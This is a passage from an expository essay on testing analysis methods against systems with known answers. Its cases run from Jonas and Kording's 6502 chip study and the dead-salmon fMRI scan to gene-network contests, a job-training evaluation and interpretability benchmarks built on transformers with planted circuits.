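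They also measured how often transistors switch together, using 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs had almost no correlation, so it would seem safe to treat the transistors as independent. But that assumption failed badly when they looked at all 64 together. Weak correlations add up because there are so many pairs. If n units have equal variance and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their total is larger than it would be for independent units by a factor of

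1 + (n − 1)r

For 64 units and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 4.15, so moments when many units switch at once are much more common than they would be if the units were independent. Neuroscientists have also found weak correlations between pairs of nerve cells alongside strong correlations across groups, and they often hope to learn from this pattern how the cells interact. The chip's parts interact in a very simple way and produce a very similar pattern, so the pattern reveals little about the kind of interaction that produced it.

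Average activity over a region of the chip looks much like a recording of brain waves. Different regions have their own rhythms, and power falls off with frequency roughly as a power law, which many people take as a sign that a system keeps itself close to a tipping point. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks from a chip. They regard the rhythms as a by-product of its calculations. The rhythms might reveal when some steps happen, but not what the chip is calculating.

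Granger causality uses the same kind of regional signal to look for influences between regions. Signal A "Granger-causes" signal B if the pasts of A and B together predict B's next value better than B's past alone. Jonas and Kording applied this to the registers, the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic), the status bits (which record facts about the latest result, such as whether it was zero) and two parts of the decoder. They correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But in Donkey Kong the method also reported a link between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, which is obvious from the design.

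Such errors are expected, because one thing can predict another without affecting it. If one church clock runs ten seconds ahead of another, its chimes perfectly predict the other's, but stopping it would not stop the other. The two parts of the decoder work on the same instruction at the same time, which may be why the method linked them. Granger causality probably came closest to producing a diagram that an engineer would recognise. But only someone who already knew how the chip worked could have told which arrows to trust, or what the regions were sending one another.

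The last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It starts with a large table X that has one row for each transistor and one column for each moment, and approximates it as the product of two much smaller tables:

X ≈ WH

With six components, H contains six patterns of activity over time, and W gives six numbers for each transistor, showing how much each pattern contributes to its activity. None of the numbers may be negative. Jonas and Kording chose six by hand because it gave the results that were easiest to interpret, then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns matched the two phases of the clock that synchronises the chip's parts. Another matched the read-write signal, which indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

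This was a success, since the chip couldn't run without either signal, but it didn't show what the chip does with the numbers it reads. Jonas and Kording could name the patterns only because they had the list of 25 signals to compare them with, which researchers studying a brain would not have.

### Breaking one gate in an adder

A one-bit adder shows how a lesion can give a correct result that still misleads people. The adder takes one binary digit from each of two numbers, A and B, and a carry from the place to the right. It produces one digit of the sum and a carry for the place to the left.

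| A | B | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of these in a row can add two eight-bit numbers. Suppose we remove the gate that produces the carry from the ones place, so that this carry is always 0. Nothing carries into the ones place, so it should produce a carry only when both numbers end in 1 in binary, and only those sums go wrong. The chip still adds 2 and 4 correctly, but it gives 2 as the sum of 3 and 1.

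Two hypothetical games each clear some memory before they draw anything. The first counts through the addresses one at a time. With the gate missing, it counts 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever and never draws its first frame. The second clears two addresses at a time and counts 0, 2, 4, 6, so it never needs the missing carry and starts as usual.

A lesion study would show that the gate is essential to the first game and irrelevant to the second. Both findings would be true, but the gate's function is not specific to the first game. If a programmer rewrote that game to count in twos, it would run on the same chip without the gate. Testing more games would give a longer list of those that need the gate, but finding out what they have in common would require looking at what the programs compute.

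The gate's function is much easier to identify by testing the adder by itself. An experimenter can try all eight combinations of inputs before and after the lesion. The sum digit never changes, and the carry changes only for the four combinations in which at least two inputs are 1. So the gate's output shows whether at least two of the three inputs are 1. Jonas and Kording similarly write that lesions would be far more meaningful if the experimenter could also control the exact code the chip was running.

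### Why correct findings did not add up to an explanation

Most of the findings about the chip were accurate, but the problem was what people would normally infer from them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several steps that researchers tend to skip when they infer a mechanism from an observation. The paper draws on the history of neuroscience to advise people who study artificial neural networks.

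Finding information in a part of a system doesn't show that the system uses it there. Researchers can tell from activity across much of the human visual system what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. Similarly, the activity of the transistors with tuning curves contains information about brightness, but the chip doesn't use those transistors to set brightness. To check whether a system uses some information, Hu and colleagues suggest changing or removing it and seeing whether later stages change as expected.

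This doesn't account for every failure. The factorisation found the clock and the read-write signal, which the chip does use, but nobody could tell from the result what these signals were for.

Lesions show that a part is causally relevant, which is different from showing its causal role, the job it does. Hu and colleagues give an example from songbirds. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they permanently destroy the region, the song suffers at first and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so the immediate effect exaggerated what the region itself contributes.

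Lesions in a simulated chip are easier to interpret than lesions in a bird because the chip can't recover from damage, but they still didn't identify what any single transistor does. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating the supposed function, then working out what should change and what should stay the same. With the carry missing, sums of two odd numbers should come out too small by exactly two, and all other sums should be correct. Very few other hypotheses would predict that, but many would predict that some game fails to start.

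Even a complete list of what each part does would leave out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on the motor cortex of mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in a region on both sides of its brain predicts which movement it will make. The two sides might hold the plan for the movement independently, or one might depend on the other.

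When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity went off course but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. So either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which the experimenters could not have learned by silencing only one side.

Jonas and Kording broke one transistor at a time, so they couldn't have found two transistors that back each other up. The 1,565 transistors that were harmless to break individually form more than 1.2 million pairs. A computer could perhaps test every pair on a simulated chip, but larger groups or larger systems soon have too many combinations to test.

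Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis. This seems right for the chip, where a single transistor was too small to explain much and averaging over a region blurred together the signals that mattered. The useful units were the adders, registers and decoders in between.

### Objections

Jonas presented the work at a meeting at MIT in 2015. Some neuroscientists told him they had once had the same idea, and others told him he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told the magazine that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip, but brains evolved. Brains have much redundancy, behave differently from one occasion to the next and rewire themselves as they learn. Sejnowski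 said that in a brain "the software is the hardware", whereas in a computer the two are separate.

Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has far fewer modules than a brain, one type of transistor where the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and no randomness. They see little reason to expect any of the methods to give more meaningful results on brains, though they concede that tuning curves may suit brains somewhat better if brain areas are more specialised.

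The objection about software seems more serious than this reply implies. Donkey Kong and Pitfall run on the same chip and differ because of the programs in their cartridges, so studying the chip's transistors could not have revealed much about the games. A brain, like a trained neural network, stores what it has learned in its own connections. A neuron that responds to faces may therefore have something to do with faces, even though a transistor that responds to brightness has nothing to do with brightness. So the lesion and tuning results may make those two methods look worse than they are. The objection is a weaker defence of Granger causality, which Jonas and Kording applied to the chip's actual modules.

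Redundancy can make lesions harder to interpret. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. The activity of some of these neurons closely followed the animals' swimming, yet the effects of destroying them varied widely. The fish swam more often after damage to one area that researchers had thought important for swimming.

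Critics can also object that Jonas and Kording gave the methods poor data. They recorded only the start of each game, because their simulator was too slow for anyone to play and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls. They acknowledge that many of the chip's internal states never occurred, which would have hurt the factorisation in particular. They could have written small programs that exercised one function at a time, but chose not to, because nobody can make an animal's brain run chosen code.

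That is a fair reason for the choice, but it limits what the study shows. The adder example suggests that a few well-chosen sums could have revealed more than any amount of data from the games. Benster similarly criticises Jonas and Kording for never trying stimulation. An experimenter could control the voltages on one transistor to learn how it works, do the same with a handful to discover the logic gates, and then move up to adders and whole modules. Combined with the wiring list, this might produce a description that would satisfy an engineer. Benster admits that the plan is harder to follow in a brain, since nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has a similar hierarchy. The plan may suit artificial networks better, because researchers can feed them any input and set any unit to any value.

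Jonas and Kording also used fairly basic methods. They call these "classic", the sort that graduate students learn, and expect newer ones to give some further insight. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, the rehabilitation hospital where Kording then worked, also noted in its account of the study that they had not tried every existing method. Engineers already have better methods for studying chips.

In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, language models that can run commands and write programs, on circuits they had not seen before. In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a circuit's layout, the geometric plan from which a factory makes a chip, with all the internal names removed. The circuit had about 1,900 logic gates, and so probably more transistors than the 6502. The agent traced the wires, simulated the circuit and worked out that the circuit found the largest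 of several numbers, added up their exponentials and scaled the results. It then wrote its own version, which matched the original in every one of more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. The whole job took less than ten minutes.

So a circuit of this size isn't beyond understanding. But the agent worked as an engineer would, using knowledge of logic gates and what circuits are usually for, and it didn't need tuning curves or brain rhythms. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a correct result is weak evidence of understanding. An agent could have passed the same check by copying out the wiring, which would be accurate but not compact. In another task, agents had to find faults in a circuit. The share of their work spent studying the circuit's structure fell from 33 per cent to 2 per cent when Zhou and colleagues reworded the instructions. The agents still succeeded about as often, in three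 runs out of five compared with six out of nine before, though so few runs would reveal only a large difference.

Another objection, suggested by the agent's knowledge of electronics, is that no theory guided Jonas and Kording's search. Brown had argued before their study that neuroscientists keep collecting effects without a shared theory of the mechanisms behind them, and should design experiments to test particular mechanisms. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, similarly argues that the chip study had complete data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs. Jonas and Kording largely agree, and write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip has them.

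*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how much this kind of knowledge helps. AI agents were given 18 circuits to rebuild. They could set the inputs and read the outputs, but they could not look inside. In 324 trials they received almost no information about what the circuit was for. They named the specific type of circuit in 183 of those trials, named a broader class in another 24, and did not recognise the circuit in the remaining 117. All 51 complete successes came from trials in which the agent had named the type or the class.

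In one successful trial, an agent noticed that a constant input produced one non-zero result for every 1,024 samples. This and other clues suggested a Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. The agent then knew what to look for and worked out details as fine as the rounding rule.

Some of this pattern may arise because circuits that are easy to recognise are also easy to rebuild, so theory may matter less than the figures suggest. Gou and colleagues ran another 324 trials in which they told the agents the circuit's purpose and the role of every input and output. The number of complete successes was again 51, and the average score rose only from 28.3 to 31.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Even when agents identified the exact type of circuit for themselves, they rebuilt it correctly only about a quarter of the time. It seems that a general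 idea of what a system does is useful mainly as a source of experiments, and that the details still take a lot of work.

The objection about theory doesn't contradict Jonas and Kording's main conclusion that more data and the usual analyses won't be enough. It is also of limited help to neuroscientists, because engineers have a theory of circuits from having invented them, and neuroscientists have no comparable theory of the brain. Seol proposes that the arrangement of cells in different brain areas could supply one, but concedes that this arrangement only narrows down what an area might compute.

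Another possible objection is that Jonas and Kording never defined success precisely. They judged that their results fell well short of a "satisfying" understanding, but another reader might disagree. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose a stricter standard, based on Lazebnik's idea that people who understand a thing can fix it. Under this standard, someone who has reverse-engineered a system should have a short summary of it and be able to use the summary to work out the smallest set of changes that would make the system do something else. This rules out using a full simulation as the summary or replacing the whole system to change what it does.

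The findings about the chip fail this test too, because none of them would help someone make the 6502 subtract wherever it now adds. Gurushankar and Grover also prove, under certain assumptions, that no procedure can meet their standard for every possible system. They rely on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide for all other programs whether their behaviour has some given property. Like the hardness results for finding circuits, their result concerns the worst case, and they give several simple examples in which someone can meet the standard.

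### Since 2017

Jonas and Kording hoped that other researchers would use the chip to test better methods. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a successful analysis of the 6502 using the methods of neuroscience. Kording has since turned to studying the rules of learning, first with Benjamin Lansdell and then with Lillicrap. Researchers can't test that approach on the 6502, because engineers drew its wiring by hand and it doesn't learn.

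## Tests with known answers in neuroscience, gene networks and economics

The chip study was a known-answer test, and the methods it tested mostly failed. Researchers in other fields have run similar tests, some decades earlier, and the results have sometimes been good. Even the failures were often useful, because they showed which assumption was wrong.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which researchers take as a sign of activity in nearby neurons. They divide the brain into small boxes called voxels, sometimes as many as 130,000. To find the regions involved in a task, they test each voxel separately to see whether its signal differs between the task and rest.

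Craig Bennett and his colleagues needed an object with several kinds of tissue to test their scanner before a study of how people respond to social scenes. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, they tried a pumpkin, then a Cornish game hen, and finally a whole Atlantic salmon. They ran the full experiment on the dead fish. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes showing it photographs of people and asking it what each person was feeling.

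They counted a voxel as active if it belonged to a cluster of at least three voxels that each showed a difference so large that chance alone would produce it less than once in a thousand tests. By this standard, 16 of the 8,064 voxels were active. One cluster was in the salmon's brain cavity, and a smaller one was in its spinal column.

With that many tests, some false alarms are almost certain. If nothing is happening anywhere, the expected number of voxels that pass the one-in-a-thousand threshold is

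8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

The cluster rule should remove isolated false alarms, but false alarms tend to come in clumps because neighbouring voxels share noise and the usual processing blurs them together.

Statisticians had known for decades how to correct for running many tests. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which makes it very strict. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections. One limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole image, and the other limits the expected share of false alarms among the voxels reported as active. Neither correction left any active voxels, even with the limit relaxed from 5 to 25 per cent.

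The test exposed a fault in one step of the analysis, and every major fMRI software package already included a fix for it. It didn't show that brain scanning in general is unreliable. It also didn't show that the corrected methods can find real activity, since a method that never detects anything would pass too. Stricter thresholds hide some real effects, which is one reason researchers had been reluctant to use them.

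Corrections became more common afterwards. Bennett and colleagues found that 60 to 75 per cent of papers from 2008 used one, depending on which of five journals they appeared in. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) found that all but 17 of 388 papers from 2017 did.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to the salmon study. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* had already asked researchers in 2008 to account for multiple tests. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think, but Improbable Research's *Statistics lessons from a dead salmon* (2025) allows that the improvement may be a coincidence. The problem has not gone away. Among the 270 studies in Yeung's survey that looked for active clusters, 142 either used a looser initial threshold than experts recommend or did not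 report one. A loose initial threshold can produce many false clusters even after correction.

### An invented mouse that recognised a word

In 2000 John Hopfield of Princeton and Carlos Brody of New York University simulated a network of simple neurons and challenged other scientists to explain it. They presented it as an invented animal called *Mus silicium*, the sand mouse. It could recognise the spoken word "one" after hearing it once, even if a later speaker said it faster, more slowly or over background noise. Bioprocess Online (2000) reports 660 neurons, and Princeton University's *Neuroscience contest prompts "thinking about thinking"* (2000) reports 800.

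*What is a moment?* (Hopfield and Brody, 2000) described the mouse's abilities and the results of experiments on it, but not how it worked. Hopfield and Brody's website offered data on its anatomy and the activity of its neurons, and visitors could submit sound files to see how it responded. Contestants had until 1 December to explain how the mouse worked or to build a network that used the same principle to do something new (HPCwire, 2000). Hopfield and Brody would reveal the answer on 14 December.

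A Cambridge group led by the physicist David MacKay came first, and Benjamin Rahn, a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology, came second. MacKay's group needed only an hour, according to Times Higher Education's *UK physicists crack mouse brain puzzle* (2000).

The mouse recognises a word when a group of its neurons briefly fire in step, as Hopfield and Brody explained in a second paper, also called *What is a moment?* (2001). A simplified version has three neurons, each of which responds to a different sound in the word. Each starts firing at 100 impulses a second when its sound occurs, then slows down steadily. The first loses 50 impulses a second every second, the second loses 100 and the third loses 150. Suppose the sounds occur at 0, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds. After 0.6 seconds the firing rates are

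100 − 50 × 0.6 = 70
100 − 100 × 0.3 = 70
100 − 150 × 0.2 = 70

Weakly connected neurons can fire in sync when their rates are nearly equal. Another neuron that responds only to simultaneous impulses can then signal that the word has occurred. If someone says the word at half speed, the sounds occur at 0, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, and the three rates meet at 40 after 1.2 seconds. If the sounds come in a different order, the rates generally don't all meet at once.

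Someone who measured only each neuron's average firing rate would probably miss this, because the neurons are in step so briefly. But contestants could choose the sounds and observe the results, whereas Jonas and Kording had deliberately not done this with the programs on their chip. The contestants also knew that there was a principle to find and that two people had built a small network around it. Brody said the winners had shown how deduction "could lead to the answer, and only to this answer".

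The winners could also use what they had learned. One winning entry was a network of about 1,000 neurons that recognised ten words at any speed. Building a working network is much better evidence of understanding than writing a plausible essay. But the contest mainly tested the entrants' ingenuity, and it didn't produce a procedure that others could apply to another network. No one knows whether a real mouse's brain has a principle as simple as this one.

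### Guessing which genes control which

Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that bind near a gene and raise or lower its activity. Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and they have written many programs to infer from these measurements which factors control which genes. If a gene becomes active whenever a certain factor does, the factor may control the gene, or something else may control both.

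The DREAM contests have tested these programs since 2006. For the fifth contest, Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, compared methods from 29 teams and six standard programs. The data came from the bacterium *E. coli*, yeast, a simulation and a second bacterium. Biologists knew too little about the second bacterium's network to mark the answers for it. The organisers disguised the gene names and did not identify the organisms. Haury, Mordelet and colleagues (2012), who entered the contest, write in *TIGRESS* that the teams learned only afterwards that one dataset was simulated.

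Each team submitted a list of up to 100,000 links for each dataset, with the most likely first. The organisers compared the lists with links that biologists had established or, for the simulation, with the exact network that generated the data. Precision is the share of predicted links that are real. Another measure is the chance that a real link ranks above a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The table gives both measures for the three best teams overall and two standard programs, using figures from Haury and colleagues. The last column gives the rank of a list that Marbach and colleagues made by pooling all the teams' lists.

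| Data | Precision, averaged over the list | Chance of ranking a real link above a false one | Rank of the pooled list against 35 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.19–0.30 | 0.76–0.82 | 1st |
| *E. coli* | 0.07–0.12 | 0.57–0.67 | 3rd |
| Yeast | about 0.02 | 0.50–0.52 | 6th |

The simulated network was mostly a copy of the known *E. coli* network, so its wiring probably doesn't explain why the programs did so much better on it. Real cells are messier than the equations in the simulation. The *E. coli* scores may also be a little too low, because nobody has found all the bacterium's links, so some predictions counted as wrong may be right.

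The programs did hardly better than guessing on yeast. Most of them assume that the activity of a factor's gene rises and falls with that of the genes it controls. Marbach and colleagues found that this holds in *E. coli* but not in yeast, probably because yeast cells do more of their regulation after copying a gene into RNA. More measurements of the same kind would be unlikely to solve this. The researchers suggest adding other kinds of data, such as where each factor binds to the DNA.

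Pooling worked well because different programs make different mistakes. Suppose factor A controls factor B, and B controls gene C. Programs that look for correlations often add a false link from A to C, because the two vary together. Programs that predict C from a small set of factors tend to leave A out, since B already predicts C. But if A also controls C directly, these programs often miss that link, which the correlation programs find.

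Marbach and colleagues pooled the lists by averaging each link's rank. A false link that one program ranks tenth and most others rank near 50,000th ends up far down the pooled list, while a real link that they all rank in the first thousand stays near the top. Pooling three programs of different types worked better than pooling three of the same type. When they pooled random sets of 20 programs, the pooled list beat at least 19 of the 20 in 98 per cent of cases. But averaging can't remove a mistake that nearly all the programs share, as happened with yeast.

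Marbach and colleagues then did laboratory tests of 53 links from the pooled *E. coli* list that had not been established before, and found support for 23. Success varied greatly between factors. The tests supported 10 of 12 links for a factor that regulates the making of purines, which are building blocks of DNA, but none for a factor that helps the bacterium digest the sugar rhamnose. The original data included no experiments with rhamnose. They included none with copper either, yet the tests supported four of seven links for a factor that responds to copper.

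### A job-training programme and its missing control group

Economists often have to judge a programme that nobody tested in a randomised trial. They compare people who took part with people who did not, and use statistics to adjust for differences between the groups. In 1986 Robert LaLonde tried these adjustments on a programme that had been tested in a randomised trial. Imbens and Xu describe his study and reanalyse the data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024).

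The National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former drug addicts and former offenders. It assigned people at random to the training or to a control group. In LaLonde's sample of 722 men, those who had the training earned on average $886 more in 1978 than the control group.

LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). A reliable method should still have produced an estimate near $886. The survey men were older than the trainees and more likely to be married. They had also earned more in 1975, about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 for the trainees.

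| How LaLonde estimated the effect | Real control group | CPS men | PSID men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$8,870 | −$15,578 |
| The same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$4,416 | −$8,067 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $847 | $1,714 | $425 |
| Adjusted for everything available, including 1975 earnings | $662 | −$805 | −$1,228 |

The choice of method hardly mattered with the real control group, but with the survey men an economist could have concluded, depending on the method, that the training cost its participants thousands of dollars a year or that it was a great success. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the better ones. LaLonde also tried more elaborate models of who joins such programmes, which came somewhat closer to the trial's result but still gave a wide range of estimates.

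James Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that economists could use statistical tests to rule out the worst methods. Many of the remaining methods fitted the data about equally well but gave different estimates. A decade later Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that somebody with his characteristics would be in the programme, and compared trainees with survey men who had similar scores. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were available. For these men the trial gave an effect of $1,794, and the estimates from the surveys were close to it.

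Imbens and Xu found that this success depended heavily on the data. They applied a range of modern methods to the same trainees. With the CPS men, every method gave a positive effect and several came close to $1,794. With the PSID men, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. For LaLonde's original sample of men, most estimates were negative, much as Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd had found in the early 2000s. Imbens and Xu concluded that Dehejia and Wahba's trainees combined with the CPS men "appear to be an outlier".

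They also removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group. The methods' estimates were then much closer to one another, but not always to the trial's result. If the trainees differed from the men in the survey in some unrecorded way, such as perseverance, every method could give the same wrong answer.

Imbens and Xu looked for such differences by estimating the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began, when the true effect must be zero. The trial data gave an estimate close to zero, but every method gave a large negative effect with the survey men. This doesn't prove that the 1978 estimates are wrong, because they also adjust for 1975 earnings, which may be the main thing missing from the 1975 estimates. But it gives little reason to trust them, even when they happen to match the trial. LaLonde's results helped persuade economists to focus more on how people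 end up in a programme and less on the choice of formula.

### What makes a known-answer test informative

A test system has to resemble the real target in the respects that matter to the method. The dead salmon was a good test of the statistics because the noise came from a real scanner, even though a dead salmon is a poor model of a thinking person. The simulated gene data were less helpful. After the DREAM contest, Haury and colleagues tuned their program on the simulated data, and its score there rose from 88 to 105. With the same settings, its score fell from 4.4 to 3.3 on *E. coli* and from 1.1 to 0.5 on yeast.

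They later found a setting that did much better on both real networks, but by then they could see the correct answers. Anyone who tries enough settings will find some that score well by luck, so such a result needs checking on new data. The same worry applies to the job-training data. Dehejia and Wahba's version has been public for years and is now a standard test for new methods, so their developers can know in advance that the answer should be about $1,794.

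It also helps to decide beforehand what will count as success. The DREAM organisers used the same scoring formula as in their two previous contests, whereas Jonas and Kording had no agreed score. A score also has to allow for uncertainty in the known answer. LaLonde's benchmark of $886 has a standard error of $476, so the trial is consistent with any effect from about zero to $1,800. This rules out an estimate of −$8,067, but it doesn't show whether $425 or $1,714 is the better estimate.

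A good test includes a null case, in which there is nothing to find. The dead salmon was one, and so was the effect of training on earlier earnings, which training could not have changed. The DREAM organisers similarly scored 25,000 random lists to see how well guessing would do. A test should also include a case in which there is something to find, because a method too cautious to detect anything would still pass the null case.

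Null cases can also help when nobody knows the main answer. Imbens and Xu reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that recorded their earnings for six years before they won. A prize can't change what someone earned before winning it, and when Imbens and Xu estimated effects on those earlier earnings, they found no sign of a hidden difference between winners of large and small prizes. This makes the estimated effect on later earnings more credible, even though there was no trial to compare it with.

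## Tests with known answers for neural-network interpretability

Nobody knows the procedure that an ordinary trained network follows, so researchers have to supply the answer themselves when they want to test an interpretability method against a known one. Some build networks that carry out a program they wrote. Others generate artificial network activity from features they chose. Researchers also try their methods on networks with random weights, which serve as null cases because they have learned nothing.

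### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Most of these tests use transformers, the kind of network behind language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, do further calculations on each list separately.

A circuit is a subset of these parts and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. To find one, researchers ablate a part or connection and see whether the output changes. They may replace its signal with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a different input. The last method is called resampling or activation patching. Suppose a network completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If a researcher replaces one head's activity with its activity on the same sentence about Italy,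 and the network now answers "Rome", that head probably carries information about the country.

Several programs automate the search. ACDC goes through the connections one at a time and drops those whose signal can be replaced with little change in the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates all the effects from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a slight change in each signal. These estimates can be wrong when a slight change has no effect but a large one does, so a variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the original signal and its replacement. Subnetwork probing trains switches to turn off as much of the network as possible while preserving the behaviour.

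A sparse autoencoder looks for what a network represents instead of which parts do the work. It approximates the network's activity x, a list of n numbers, as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The dictionary usually has many more than n directions, but nearly all the weights z are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each direction d will be a feature, such as "legal language". They need a large dictionary because networks seem to store more than n features by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

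### Planting an algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of the paper's programs computes, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x a c x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to the current token.

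The compiler lists the program's operations and how they depend on one another. It works out every value that each variable can take, which is possible because the inputs have a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length. Then it converts each operation on a single token into an MLP, which can work as a lookup table, and each operation that combines tokens into an attention head. It arranges these in layers, reserves separate places for each variable in each token's list of numbers, and writes out the weights. In the example, each list has 14 numbers, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

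A network like this is easy to read, but unlike in a trained network, most of its weights are zero and its features don't overlap. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to carry out the same kind of program with more natural weights. They assigned each step of a program to a head or MLP in the network, then made matching changes to the program and the network during training. For the input c x a, the program outputs the fractions 0, 1/2 and 1/3. If we overwrite its marks with the marks for x x a, it outputs 1, 1 and 2/3 instead. Training pushes the network to give these new outputs too when we replace the assigned MLP's activity with its activity on x x a.

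This wasn't enough, because parts with no assigned step did some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activity of those parts during training and penalised any effect on the output. They produced InterpBench, a collection of 86 networks whose weights look much like those of normally trained networks.

The planted answers are not quite certain. Some parts of the networks were assigned no role in the planted circuits. Replacing their signals with averages did not change the output, but replacing them with zeros sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", though many researchers distrust replacement with zeros as a test.

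### What search programs and agents recovered

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 16 of the networks and measured how well each one ranked real connections above false ones. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no clear difference between them. Subnetwork probing did nearly as well when it worked on connections instead of whole parts, while plain EAP did poorly. The planted circuits also showed a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, which an earlier comparison against circuits that people had found by hand had not.

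The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Their gradients were very small, perhaps because the researchers trained them until they made no errors, and small gradients would put plain EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such small networks will not give faithful results on large language models. That doesn't quite follow if a planted network can be harder to analyse than a natural one in some respects.

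Once researchers have found a circuit, they still need to explain what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 of the planted circuits, with 163 components in total. The agent sees the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it examines the activity, proposes a role and tests the proposal by changing the activity. It then chooses one of five labels, such as "indicator" for a component that detects some property of a token, and writes a description. Finally, it describes the task the whole network performs.

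The best agent for labels, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 79 per cent of them right. The best for task descriptions, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 83 per cent right. The label result is less impressive than it looks, because many labels can be guessed from the type of component. Of the 163 components, 72 are labelled "mapper", and the counts suggest that all of these are MLPs and that 32 of the 43 attention heads are "aggregators". Somebody who knew this could score about 64 per cent without examining any activity, by labelling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator. The written descriptions of components were weaker, and the best average score was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

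An agent may also work out the task from the examples alone. Khan and colleagues let Claude Code, a general coding agent, choose its own method for 31 of the tasks. It changed the network's activity in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. Yet it described the tasks correctly as often as the structured procedure did with the same language model. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the mechanism.

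When the structured procedure failed, the problem was more often in the testing than in the hypotheses. Some of the planned tests didn't address the hypothesis, and some of the code crashed. The agent that used GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded.

Khan and colleagues left out a famous circuit in case the agents had read about it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) report that their agent seemed competitive with human experts on six published circuit analyses, but its language model showed signs of having memorised at least one of them and could guess others from superficial cues. The published answers were also sometimes doubtful. One attention head had been described as attending to the previous token, but in 150 passages of ordinary text it attended most to that token only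 42 per cent of the time.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They replace the signals outside it and check how closely the outputs match those of the full network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score.

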